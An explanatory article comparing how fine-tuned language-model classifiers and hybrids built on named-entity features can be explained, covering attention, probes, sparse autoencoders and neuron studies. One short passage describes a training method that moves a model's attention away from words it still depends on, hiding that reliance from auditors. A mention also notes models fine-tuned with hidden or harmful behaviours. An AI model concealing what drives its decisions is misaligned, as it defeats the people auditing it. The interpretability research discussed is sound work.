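# Explaining text classifiers: fine-tuned language models compared with hybrids that use named-entity features

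## The two kinds of classifier and what an explanation must show

Text classification means assigning a text to one category from a predefined list. For example, a mail filter separates spam from ordinary email, and a newspaper archive sorts its articles by topic. The category is called a label, and a program that assigns labels is called a classifier. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled.

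An end-to-end classifier is a language model trained further on labelled texts, so that it goes from raw text to label without intermediate features chosen by people. A hybrid classifier also uses linguistic features that people have defined and named, such as the number of organisations a text mentions. The usual argument for hybrids is that a person can follow their decisions. Anyone building or judging a classifier needs to know why the end-to-end kind is harder to explain, which methods help, and how much accuracy they would lose by choosing a more readable one.

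The running example is an invented sentence, "Reuters reported on Monday that Apple will open an office in Dublin". The classifier has to label it as news or opinion. All weights and probabilities given for it are also invented.

### Features and logistic regression

A feature is a number that describes one property of a text. The simplest scheme, the bag of words, has one feature for every word in the vocabulary, with the value 1 if the text contains the word and 0 if it does not. In the example, the features for "Reuters" and "reported" are 1 and the feature for "disgraceful" is 0. A bag of words discards word order, so builders often add features for short phrases such as "not good", but the number of possible phrases soon becomes unwieldy. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, point out that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows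 a trillion different three-word phrases. In one set of film reviews they used, 93% of the three-word phrases occurred only once.

Logistic regression is a standard way to get from features to a label. It multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the features, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The sum z is the logit, the raw score for a class, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it into a probability. If p is the probability of "news", a higher value of a feature with a positive weight makes "news" more likely, and a higher value of one with a negative weight makes "opinion" more likely. Each term of the sum depends on only one feature, so a person can inspect the terms separately.

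Logistic regression over named features is a transparent model because a person can recompute its decision by hand and know what each feature stands for. If the inputs were 300 anonymous numbers, the sum would be just as easy to check, but nobody would know what the numbers represented.

### Fine-tuned language models

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) set out the method that most end-to-end classifiers still follow. BERT is a transformer, a type of neural network in which the representation of each word draws on the other words in the text. They first pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), hid most of these, and trained the network to predict the originals from the context on both sides. This step needs no labels. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task.

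For classification, BERT's input begins with a special marker before the first word. The smaller version of the model computes an embedding at the marker's position, a list of 768 numbers that represents the whole text. An added output layer converts the embedding into a logit for each label. With two labels, this layer has 1,536 weights, which fine-tuning adjusts together with the model's 110 million existing parameters. Nobody assigns a meaning to any of the 768 numbers, and Devlin and colleagues note that the embedding is not a meaningful representation of a sentence before fine-tuning.

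BERT is an encoder, a model that turns text into embeddings and does not generate text. Its successors changed the training more than the principle. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's design but trained it for longer, on 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16. In *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) presented ModernBERT, which accepts 8,192 tokens at a time instead of BERT's 512. In *UltraBERT*, the most recent advance, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) presented an encoder that scores 91.0 on GLUE, a standard collection of nine language-understanding tasks. They also trained encoders on up to 8.8 trillion tokens and found that scores on such tasks stopped rising after one or two trillion. All these models are hard to explain because the label still depends on a list of unnamed numbers.

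Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, can also classify text. One way is to add an output layer and fine-tune the model, as with BERT. Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, did this with Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. It correctly labelled 93.3% of news items on AG News, a benchmark with four topics, compared with 90.6% for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and 88.4% for logistic regression. Another way is to list the labels in a prompt and have the model write one of them. A prompted model with 27 billion parameters reached 89.0%.

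Fine-tuned encoders and prompted language models each score higher on some tasks. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared fine-tuned encoders with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 using F1, which combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of true cases the classifier finds. The best encoder led on AG News by 94.6 to 91.4, and the best prompted model led on film reviews by 96.5 to 94.8. Stronger language models have appeared since, so these gaps may have changed. The difference in price was much larger. A million AG News requests cost between 6 and 10 dollars with the encoders and between 276 and 1,272 dollars with the prompted models. In *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026), a study of German climate news, BERT fine-tuned on thousands of sentences scored about five F1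 points above a language model with eight examples in its prompt. A fine-tuned encoder is therefore still a serious candidate where labelled data exist, and how to explain it is still a practical question.

### Named-entity recognition

Named-entity recognition (NER) finds the names in a text and gives each one a type. Keraghel, Morbieu and Nadif (2024), in *Recent Advances in Named Entity Recognition*, define the output as a set of triples: the position where the name starts, the position where it ends, and its type. The types usually include persons, organisations and places, and often dates and other expressions of time. In the example sentence, a recogniser should find four entities:

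| Entity | Word position | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 1 | organisation |
| Monday | 4 | date |
| Apple | 6 | organisation |
| Dublin | 12 | place |

An entity feature is a number or tag derived from this output. The simplest are counts, which here are two organisations, one date, one place and no persons. Anyone can check these counts against the sentence, but they leave out a good deal. Reuters is the source of the story and Apple is its subject, but each adds one to the organisation count.

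The recogniser can also be wrong. "Apple" may mean a company or a fruit, depending on the context. If the recogniser misses the company, the organisation count drops to one, and every later step works correctly but with the wrong count. Early recognisers used handwritten rules and lists of names, which people could read. Transformers now set the standard in this task, as Keraghel and colleagues describe. A feature with a clear name may therefore come from a network as opaque as BERT, and a full explanation of the decision would have to cover that network too.

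### Two designs called "hybrid"

Researchers use "hybrid" for two designs that differ greatly in what a person can read. One is a simple model with richer features (an enriched simple model), and the other is a language model with added features (a feature-augmented language model).

*Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) describes a clear example of an enriched simple model, a logistic regression that decides whether one sentence follows from another. It uses 17 features, eight of which concern entities. Its designers chose logistic regression partly because a person can interpret each weight directly.

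Other enriched simple models are less transparent. *LinguaSynth* (Zhang and Mo, 2025) also uses logistic regression, to sort newsgroup posts by topic. Its inputs include about 20,000 word features, the shares of nine entity types, and 600 unnamed coordinates from two kinds of embedding. Zhang and Mo call the model fully interpretable because every input has a weight. Under the definition given above, only part of the model is transparent, because a reader can't tell what a weight on an unnamed coordinate means.

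Singh and colleagues built a classifier that uses embeddings only during training. A language model computes an embedding for each word or short phrase, and training fits one set of weights that converts every embedding to a single number. The finished classifier stores these numbers in a dictionary and no longer needs the language model. It classifies a text by looking up the words and phrases and adding their numbers. A person can recompute any decision this way, but the reason a phrase received its number still lies in the language model.

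A feature-augmented language model keeps the language model and adds features to it. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) describes a system that predicts quality ratings for German texts by joining the embedding of the whole text to hand-crafted features such as readability and lexical diversity. *Enriching BERT with Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Document Classification* (2019) takes a similar approach, using facts about a document, including its author and publisher, and embeddings derived from the Wikidata database. Features can also be added within the text itself. The system in *DUTH at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), built to classify propaganda techniques, replaces people's names with the tag PERSON before passing the text to BERT.

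Adding a readable feature to a language model does not make the rest of the model readable. Suppose a classifier receives the count "two organisations" alongside a BERT embedding of the example sentence. BERT still processes the word "Reuters", so the word can affect the label without going through the count. A path that lets information reach the decision without passing through the readable features is called a side channel. Replacing each name with a tag removes only part of the side channel, and only for the types of name the builder chooses to replace.

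### Explanations of a decision

With a transparent model, the calculation itself is the explanation. For other models, people use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has made its decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the most common form for text, which scores every word by its importance to the prediction. These scores are called attributions, and software usually displays them by colouring the words. Most of these methods work on a finished model without retraining it, which is a large part of their appeal.

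Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one decision, such as why a sentence about Apple was classified as news. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all texts, for instance that mentions of organisations generally make it more likely to predict news. Logistic regression provides both. Its weights are a global explanation, and multiplying them by the feature values of one text gives a local one. Word attributions for a fine-tuned BERT are only local, so a builder who has examined them for fifty sentences may still not know how the model will classify the next one.

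### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between the faithfulness of an explanation, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning, and its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans. An explanation can have either property without the other.

Suppose an end-to-end classifier gives the example sentence a 0.95 probability of being news. Replacing "reported" with "said" and "will open" with "plans" lowers the probability to 0.94. Replacing only "Reuters" with "The Gazette" lowers it to 0.40 and changes the label to opinion. An explanation tool highlights "reported" and "will open" in the original sentence. A reader who hasn't seen these results will probably accept that explanation, because people expect a news item to contain reporting verbs and plain statements about future events.

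The classifier's label depended on the name of the news agency and hardly at all on the highlighted words. This could happen if most of the news items in the training data came from Reuters. The name would then be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the world. The tool's explanation was plausible but unfaithful. A faithful one would have highlighted only "Reuters". Many readers would have thought that odd, but it would have been far more useful to the builder, who could have found the fault before an article from a small local paper arrived.

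Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more serious case, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome.

Asking people whether an explanation looks good therefore cannot establish that it is faithful, and neither can measuring whether they work better with it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights are unrelated to the model's computation. Sun treats this benefit as a third property, utility, separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

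Explanations that a language model writes about its own answers are especially prone to this problem. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training on human feedback may work against faithful self-explanation, and that most evaluations reward plausibility. It also notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness. Two years later, Sun still counts reliable evaluation among the hard problems.

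Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and kind of text. They also treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify. Attention weights, which govern how much each word in a transformer draws on the others, were once considered inherently interpretable, until several studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. Hybrids call for the same caution. In Zhang and Mo's classifier, the weights on the nine entity types are exact, but an explanation built from them alone would omit whatever the 600 unnamed coordinates contributed.

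## Tracing one decision through each classifier

### Logistic regression over entity counts

The example sentence, "Reuters reported on Monday that Apple will open an office in Dublin", names two organisations, one date and one place. Suppose a hybrid classifier passes only these three counts to a logistic regression, which computes the logit for "news".

| Term | Count | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
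| Constant | | | −0.8 |
| Organisations | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Dates | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Places | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Logit | | | 1.2 |

A logit of 1.2 corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹·²) = 0.77, so the label is "news". The same calculation works for any other counts. Without "on Monday", the logit would be 0.3 and the probability 0.57. If the entity recogniser failed to detect "Apple", they would be 0.8 and 0.69.

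One date adds 0.9 to the logit whatever else the text contains. Its effect on the probability varies because the logistic curve flattens towards 0 and 1. If a text already has a logit of 3, a date raises the probability only from 0.95 to 0.98. Contributions to the logit are therefore easier to compare across texts than changes in probability.

This explanation is complete, but the classifier can still be wrong. "Apple and Reuters disgraced themselves in Dublin on Monday" has the same counts, so it also gets a probability of 0.77, although it is plainly an opinion. The cause of the mistake is easy to find in the table, which has no row for the word "disgraced".

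### From words to a label in BERT

Now suppose a fine-tuned BERT classifies the same sentence. BERT first splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces. It might break a rare surname into several pieces, but assume here that each of the twelve words is one token. With a marker at each end, the input has 14 tokens.

Each token then receives a vector of 768 numbers. Devlin and colleagues form it by adding three learned vectors, one for the token itself, one for its position and one for its segment, which indicates which text the token belongs to when the input is a pair. At this point the vector for "Apple" holds no information about the neighbouring words, so it would be the same in a sentence about fruit if "Apple" were in the same position.

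Attention brings in the context. From each token's vector the model computes three shorter ones, called the query q, the key k and the value v, using matrices that it learned in training. It compares the query of token i with the key of every token j and turns the results into weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in the query vector, and the dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the products. The weights for each token are positive and add up to 1. Suppose only three words mattered for "Apple", with scores qᵢ·kⱼ/√d of 2 for "Apple" itself, 1 for "open" and 0 for "Dublin". The weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output for "Apple" would blend the three values in those proportions.

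The smaller BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that compute attention weights in parallel using different matrices. For 14 tokens, the 144 heads produce 28,224 weights.

After attention, each layer passes every token's vector through a feed-forward network with 3,072 hidden units, called neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, applies a nonlinear function to it, and uses the result to scale a fixed output vector. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the effect of a whole layer on a token's vector r as a running sum:

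r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

Here, a is the attention output and m is the feed-forward output. BERT also rescales the vector after each addition. From the second layer on, attention combines vectors that already mix information from several tokens, so the vector at the position of "Apple" no longer represents "Apple" alone.

The classifier takes its label from the final vector at the opening marker, h. The output layer computes a logit for each label as z = Wh + b. With two labels, only the difference between the logits affects the probability:

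z_news − z_opinion = (w_news − w_opinion)·h + (b_news − b_opinion)

This step is a logistic regression with 768 features. Anyone with the model could print the same kind of table as before, with 768 rows. One row might read "coordinate 412, value −1.3, weight 0.02, contribution −0.026". Coordinate 412 has no name, and its value depends on all 14 tokens. Concept bottlenecks are meant to supply the missing names by forcing every prediction through a layer of named concepts.

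The effect of one word also depends on the others. Take a simplified neuron that computes max(0, r + s − 1), where r is 1 if the text contains "Reuters" and s is 1 if it contains "reported". The neuron's value is 1 if the text contains both words and 0 otherwise. Removing either word lowers the value from 1 to 0, so the two effects add up to 2, although the value was only 1. There is no single correct way to divide the credit between the words, and attribution methods differ partly in the rule they use. BERT has 36,864 neurons, and those in later layers use the outputs of earlier ones. "Monday" contributed 0.9 in the logistic regression, but its contribution in BERT depends on what replaces it and on the rest of the sentence.

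The builder can record every number in BERT's calculation, but BERT is still opaque because there are so many numbers, almost none of them has a name, and their effects do not combine by simple addition.

### The debate over attention weights

Attention weights look like an explanation because they are positive, add up to 1 and each belong to a word, so software can colour the words by weight. By 2019 many researchers were presenting such pictures as insight into a model's decisions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the weights do explain those decisions. They worked mainly with a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions, with a single attention step just before the output layer.

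Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input, and how much the output changes when the word is removed. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On AG News articles, the tau between a BiLSTM's attention weights and the gradients was only 0.35 to 0.42. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, it rose to between 0.75 and 0.77. Jain and Wallace suspected that agreement was lower in the BiLSTM because its vector for one word may carry information from all the others. If so, a large weight on a word's position need not mean that the word itself mattered. The same reasoning applies to BERT, which mixes information between tokens in twelve successive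 layers.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and gave the review a score of 0.01, where 1 is fully positive. They found other weights, concentrated on "was", that gave the same score. Even shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They concluded that highlighting the attended words could mislead readers, since very different highlighting can accompany the same prediction. However, in hospital notes where a few words clearly indicated diabetes, changing the weights did change the output.

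Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with other measures but disputed the experiment with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, bypassing the part of the network that computes them. They had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Film reviews in this dataset average 179 tokens, and the model reduces each review to one score, so we should expect many sets of weights to lead to the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

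They proposed tests that a builder could run. One replaces the learned weights with equal ones. On AG News this lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention did almost nothing there that needed explaining. On the diabetes task F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test trains a complete second model to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. For film reviews this succeeded, with an F1 of 0.905 and very different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each set of weights to a simple network that saw every word in isolation:

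| Attention weights given to the simple network | F1 on film reviews |
|---|---|
| From the original model | 0.905 |
| Equal for all words | 0.863 |
| From the copy trained to attend elsewhere | 0.700 |

The original weights carried information about which words were useful. But the copy had made nearly the same predictions with its attention on different words, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that this should worry anyone who wants one true, faithful account from attention. They concluded that whether attention can serve as an explanation depends on whether the reader needs a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

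*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a training method that moves attention away from chosen words while the model continues to rely on them. This is the more worrying result for anyone auditing a classifier, because a model trained this way could depend on "Reuters" while its attention map shows little attention on the name.

The 2019 experiments used networks with one attention step, whereas BERT has 144 heads. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two later methods for transformers. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of all layers together, and relevance propagation traces the score back through the feed-forward networks as well. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), the debate also led researchers to intervene on the heads themselves instead of only looking at their patterns. *Attention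 Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the matter contested. The safe reading is that attention weights record where a head drew its information from. A separate test is needed to find out whether the label depended on that information.

### Information that a probe can read

The individual numbers in a model's internal vectors have no names, but together they can contain information that people do have names for, such as entity type. Researchers test for this information with a probe, a small classifier trained on the vectors while the model itself is left unchanged. To test whether BERT's sixth layer distinguishes organisations from places, a researcher collects that layer's vectors for thousands of names, labels each with its entity type, and trains a logistic regression on most of them. If the regression predicts the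 types of the remaining names well, the layer contains the information.

Probes can recover entity types from BERT's hidden layers, and entity recognisers built on BERT rely on much the same information. For tasks that label individual words, Devlin and colleagues attach an output layer to each token's final vector, although they also fine-tune the rest of the model. A fine-tuned news classifier may therefore hold a usable representation of "Apple" as an organisation, even without an organisation count as input.

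A probe can find information that the classifier does not use. Suppose h had only two coordinates, and the second was 1 whenever the text named an organisation. If the output layer had weights of 3 and 0, a probe could detect organisations perfectly even though the second coordinate had no effect on the label. In a real model the information lies along a direction in the vector instead of in one coordinate, but the same thing can happen. To show that the classifier uses the information, a researcher has to change that information in h and see whether the logit changes.

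A probe can also find structure that training did not put there. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues argue that probes, attribution methods and even some causal analyses can fail in a similar way, giving plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A sensible check is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the model and count only the difference between the two results.

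### Sparse autoencoders

A probe tests for a concept the researcher chose in advance. Other methods try to split the model into parts and name each one. Researchers long thought neurons, the most obvious parts, were unsuitable for this. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated inputs. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026) still described polysemantic neurons as widespread.

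The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this overlap. It rewrites a vector x from the model as a sum of learned directions dᵢ:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

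Training sets the vectors e and d and the constants b and c by penalising both the reconstruction error and the size of the f's, so most of the f's are zero for any one token. An fᵢ and its direction are together called a feature, which here means something the autoencoder has learned rather than something a person has defined. People or language models name each feature afterwards by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

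Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features. They found features for famous people, countries and cities, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that also responded to pictures of it. Changing a feature's strength changed the model's output in ways that matched the feature's name, which is better evidence that the model uses the feature than a probe provides.

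On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. Together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's vectors, so up to 35% may lie outside the named features. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had no rigorous way to evaluate whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. Arora and colleagues also point out that one concept can split across several learned features, and that the unexplained remainder is uninterpretable.

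### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups went back to studying neurons and found them easier to understand than expected. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that polysemantic neurons had mostly been misread. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He describes the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that his estimate depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one accepts as a single job.

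*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a related model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers made its predictions only slightly worse, raising the training loss by 2.9%. The paper also used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron. Given only that description, another model could distinguish random text from passages in which the neuron fired with 95% accuracy. Some neurons remained polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated concepts.

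In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

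A list of clean neurons can still be too long to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the same 2.9% limit to measure how many neurons 23 open models need for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even the smallest of these models is more than twice the size of the BERT in the example.

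### Using neurons to explain one label

A single two-way decision may need far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between a singular and a plural verb after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". They measured the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, which is comparable to the difference between the logits of "news" and "opinion". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this difference, kept the highest-ranked and set the others to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to recover nearly all the difference.

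If a news classifier behaved the same way, its builder could look through a few hundred neurons for any that respond to the names of news agencies, switch them off, and see whether the example sentence is still labelled news. This would show whether the network relies on "Reuters". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, which gives some reason to think that existing neuron descriptions would help. However, their fine-tuned models had learned hidden or harmful behaviours rather than a topic or genre.

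The figure of 200 neurons probably does not hold for every label. Arora and colleagues used short template sentences in which the right answer depends on whether one noun is plural, whereas the difference between news and opinion can lie in sources, verbs, tone and the order of the argument. Their list of neurons also describes the task as a whole, so a neuron on it may have played no part in the decision about a particular sentence. Even if every neuron were correctly named, the builder would still have to work out how they combine, which is more complicated than adding three contributions.

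The work is also still largely research. Anthropic researchers reported that an autoencoder applied token by token can produce thousands to millions of feature activations even for a short transcript, and that many features concern only syntax or particular words, so they tried autoencoders that work on the average of the model's internal vectors over a whole conversational turn. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models, mainly towards work with nearer-term uses in AI safety. Someone who needs to explain one disputed label can replace "Reuters" with "The Gazette" and rerun the classifier. This takes much less work than naming neurons, and it directly tests whether the label depends on the name.

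## Building a hybrid from named-entity features

A builder can give the classifier named features from the start instead of searching a network for parts that can be named. How much of a decision a person can then interpret depends on the form of the features, the named-entity recogniser, and how the builder joins the features to the classifier.

### Turning names into features

Builders can turn the four names in "Reuters reported on Monday that Apple will open an office in Dublin" into features in several ways:

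| Form | Result for the example | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts by type | 2 organisations, 1 date, 1 place | How many names of each type | Which names, and their roles |
| Particular names | Reuters = 1, Apple = 1, Dublin = 1 | Identity | Names absent from the training data |
| Database facts | 1 news agency, 1 technology company, 1 city | Kind of entity, across spellings | Names absent from the database |
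| Type tags in the text | "ORGANISATION reported on DATE that ORGANISATION will open an office in PLACE" | Position and surrounding words | Identity |

Entity counts work even for names that never appeared in the training data, but they grow with the length of the text. A long opinion column may name more organisations than a short news item simply because it has more words. Dividing each count by the number of words removes most of this effect.

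A separate feature for each name lets the classifier treat Reuters and Apple differently. In a logistic regression, the builder could spot a shortcut by looking at the weights and finding a large positive one on "Reuters". The drawback is the number of features. Most names are rare, so many weights would be based on one or two articles, and a company founded after training would have no weight.

Using facts from a database such as Wikidata as features requires an extra step, entity linking, which matches each name in the text to a database entry. "IBM" and "International Business Machines" then lead to the same entry, and a feature such as "names a news agency" also covers agencies absent from the training data. Linking can also match a name to the wrong entry. The features are readable only if the builder uses named facts from the entry rather than an embedding derived from it.

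Type tags replace names in the text, so the builder can pass the result to any classifier, including BERT. They also keep the word order, which counts discard. But with plain tags, a reader can't tell whether two mentions of ORGANISATION refer to the same company, and the surrounding words may still reveal the name, as in "the iPhone maker ORGANISATION", which can only be Apple.

### Errors in the entity recogniser

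All these features depend on the recogniser. Suppose it finds each name with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It then finds all four names in the example with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.66, so in about a third of such sentences at least one count is wrong. With ten names, the chance of finding them all falls to 35%. Real errors are not independent, because a recogniser that misreads an unusual company name will often misread it throughout an article.

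Wrong counts do not always change the label. The logistic regression over entity counts gave the example a logit of 1.2. Each organisation contributed 0.4, the date 0.9 and the place 0.3. The label changes to "opinion" only if the recogniser misses "Monday" and at least one organisation, which happens 1.9% of the time. Missing only "Monday" and "Dublin" gives a probability of exactly 0.5. The explanation is therefore wrong far more often than the label, and measuring only the classifier's accuracy would miss most of the wrong explanations.

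Recognisers can also find names that are not there. Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka (2026), in *Noise Reduction in BERT NER Models for Clinical Entity Extraction*, studied a BERT-based recogniser for medical records. In a sample text they wrote, "met" was short for "metastasis" and referred to a tumour that had spread to the brain. The recogniser labelled it as a biomarker with high probability, because MET is also a gene that doctors test for in cancer patients. It also labelled "ER" as a biomarker, with a probability of 0.999, in a sentence about a patient admitted to the emergency room, since ER can stand for "estrogen receptor".

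Such errors are hard to filter out because the recogniser's own probabilities are a poor guide to them. On a public set of hospital records, discarding biomarkers with low probabilities removed 6% of the correct ones and none of the false ones. Jiwani and colleagues then trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no conditions, on the probabilities of the flagged word and its neighbours. It removed 88% of the false biomarkers while again removing 6% of the correct ones. A person can follow every step of the tree, but conditions on quantities such as the ratio between the third and second highest probabilities would mean little to a doctor.

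Most current recognisers are neural networks, so their errors are also hard to explain. *Custom Named Entity Recognition and Topic Classification for Global Health Publications* (2026) describes the transformer version of spaCy, a popular language-processing library, which finds names with a network built on RoBERTa. *A review of named entity recognition* (Seow, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) finds that pretrained recognisers have trouble with new entities and ambiguous contexts. Handwritten rules are easy to understand, but they are rigid and generalise badly. A builder could reasonably use rules for weekdays and dates, which take few forms, and a neural recogniser for companies and people.

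The builder should also train the classifier on the recogniser's output rather than on entities marked by hand, so that the weights reflect the counts the classifier will receive in use. Replacing the recogniser later therefore changes what the weights mean, even if the new one is more accurate.

### Entity features alone

The easiest design to interpret is the linear model traced earlier, which receives only entity features. The name "Reuters" can therefore affect the label only through those features.

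The model can use only the information in its features, and it combines them in a weighted sum. This sum cannot represent a rule such as "news if the text contains either a date or a place, but not both". The builder can fix this by adding a named feature for the combination, such as "contains both a date and a place". The model stays readable as long as there are only a few such features.

### Entity markers and type vectors

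Other designs keep the language model and emphasize the names. An early example is R-BERT, which Wu and He (2019) introduced in *Enriching Pre-trained Language Model with Entity Information for Relation Classification* to classify how two things mentioned in a sentence are related. In "The kitchen is the last renovated part of the house", for example, the kitchen is a component of the house. R-BERT puts dollar signs around the first item and hash signs around the second, then runs the marked sentence through BERT. It averages BERT's final vectors over each item and combines the two averages with the vector for the whole sentence.

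Wu and He tested which parts mattered on a benchmark with nine kinds of relation:

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full R-BERT | 89.25 |
| Without the markers | 87.98 |
| Without the separate item vectors | 87.99 |
| Without either | 81.09 |

Removing either part lowered performance by about 1.3 points, but removing both lowered it by 8.2. Each part could largely make up for the loss of the other, since both indicate which two items the classifier should relate. Anyone who removed only one part at a time would have badly underestimated their importance.

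The table shows that the location of the items matters across the whole benchmark, but it does not explain any single decision. Although a person can see where the markers are, the classifier receives three lists of unnamed numbers. News classification poses a further difficulty because there is no obvious pair of names to mark.

*TIJERE* (2026), which extracts relations from reports on cyberattacks, also gives the network the type of each entity, such as hacking group for "APT29" and tool for "Mimikatz". A person can read and correct these types before the network uses them. The model then turns each type into a learned vector, and from that point a person can no longer read how the type affects the decision.

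### A lexicon joined to BERT

A lexicon is a list of words with scores, for example −0.8 for "disgraceful". A builder could make a similar list for names, with a score for each news agency. In *A Hybrid Lexicon-based and Neural Approach for eXplainable Polarity Detection*, Polignano, Basile and colleagues joined a lexicon to BERT to classify Italian tweets and reviews as positive, negative, mixed or neutral. Their model, BERT-WMAL, has two branches. One passes the text through an Italian BERT and further network layers. The other replaces each word with its lexicon score, or with 0 if the lexicon lacks the word, and passes the scores through a layer of 64 units. The model then joins the branches' outputs and passes them through another layer before it predicts.

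Anyone can read the scores that enter the second branch. The later layers mix them with each other and with BERT's output, so no score has a weight of its own in the decision. Polignano and colleagues therefore had to explain the model post hoc. One of their methods changes a word's lexicon score 100 times at random and measures how far the predicted probability moves:

importance = highest probability − lowest probability

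This experiment tests only one of the model's two branches. Changing the score of "disgraceful" leaves the word in BERT's input. If the word strongly affects BERT's output but barely affects the lexicon branch, the method will make "disgraceful" look unimportant.

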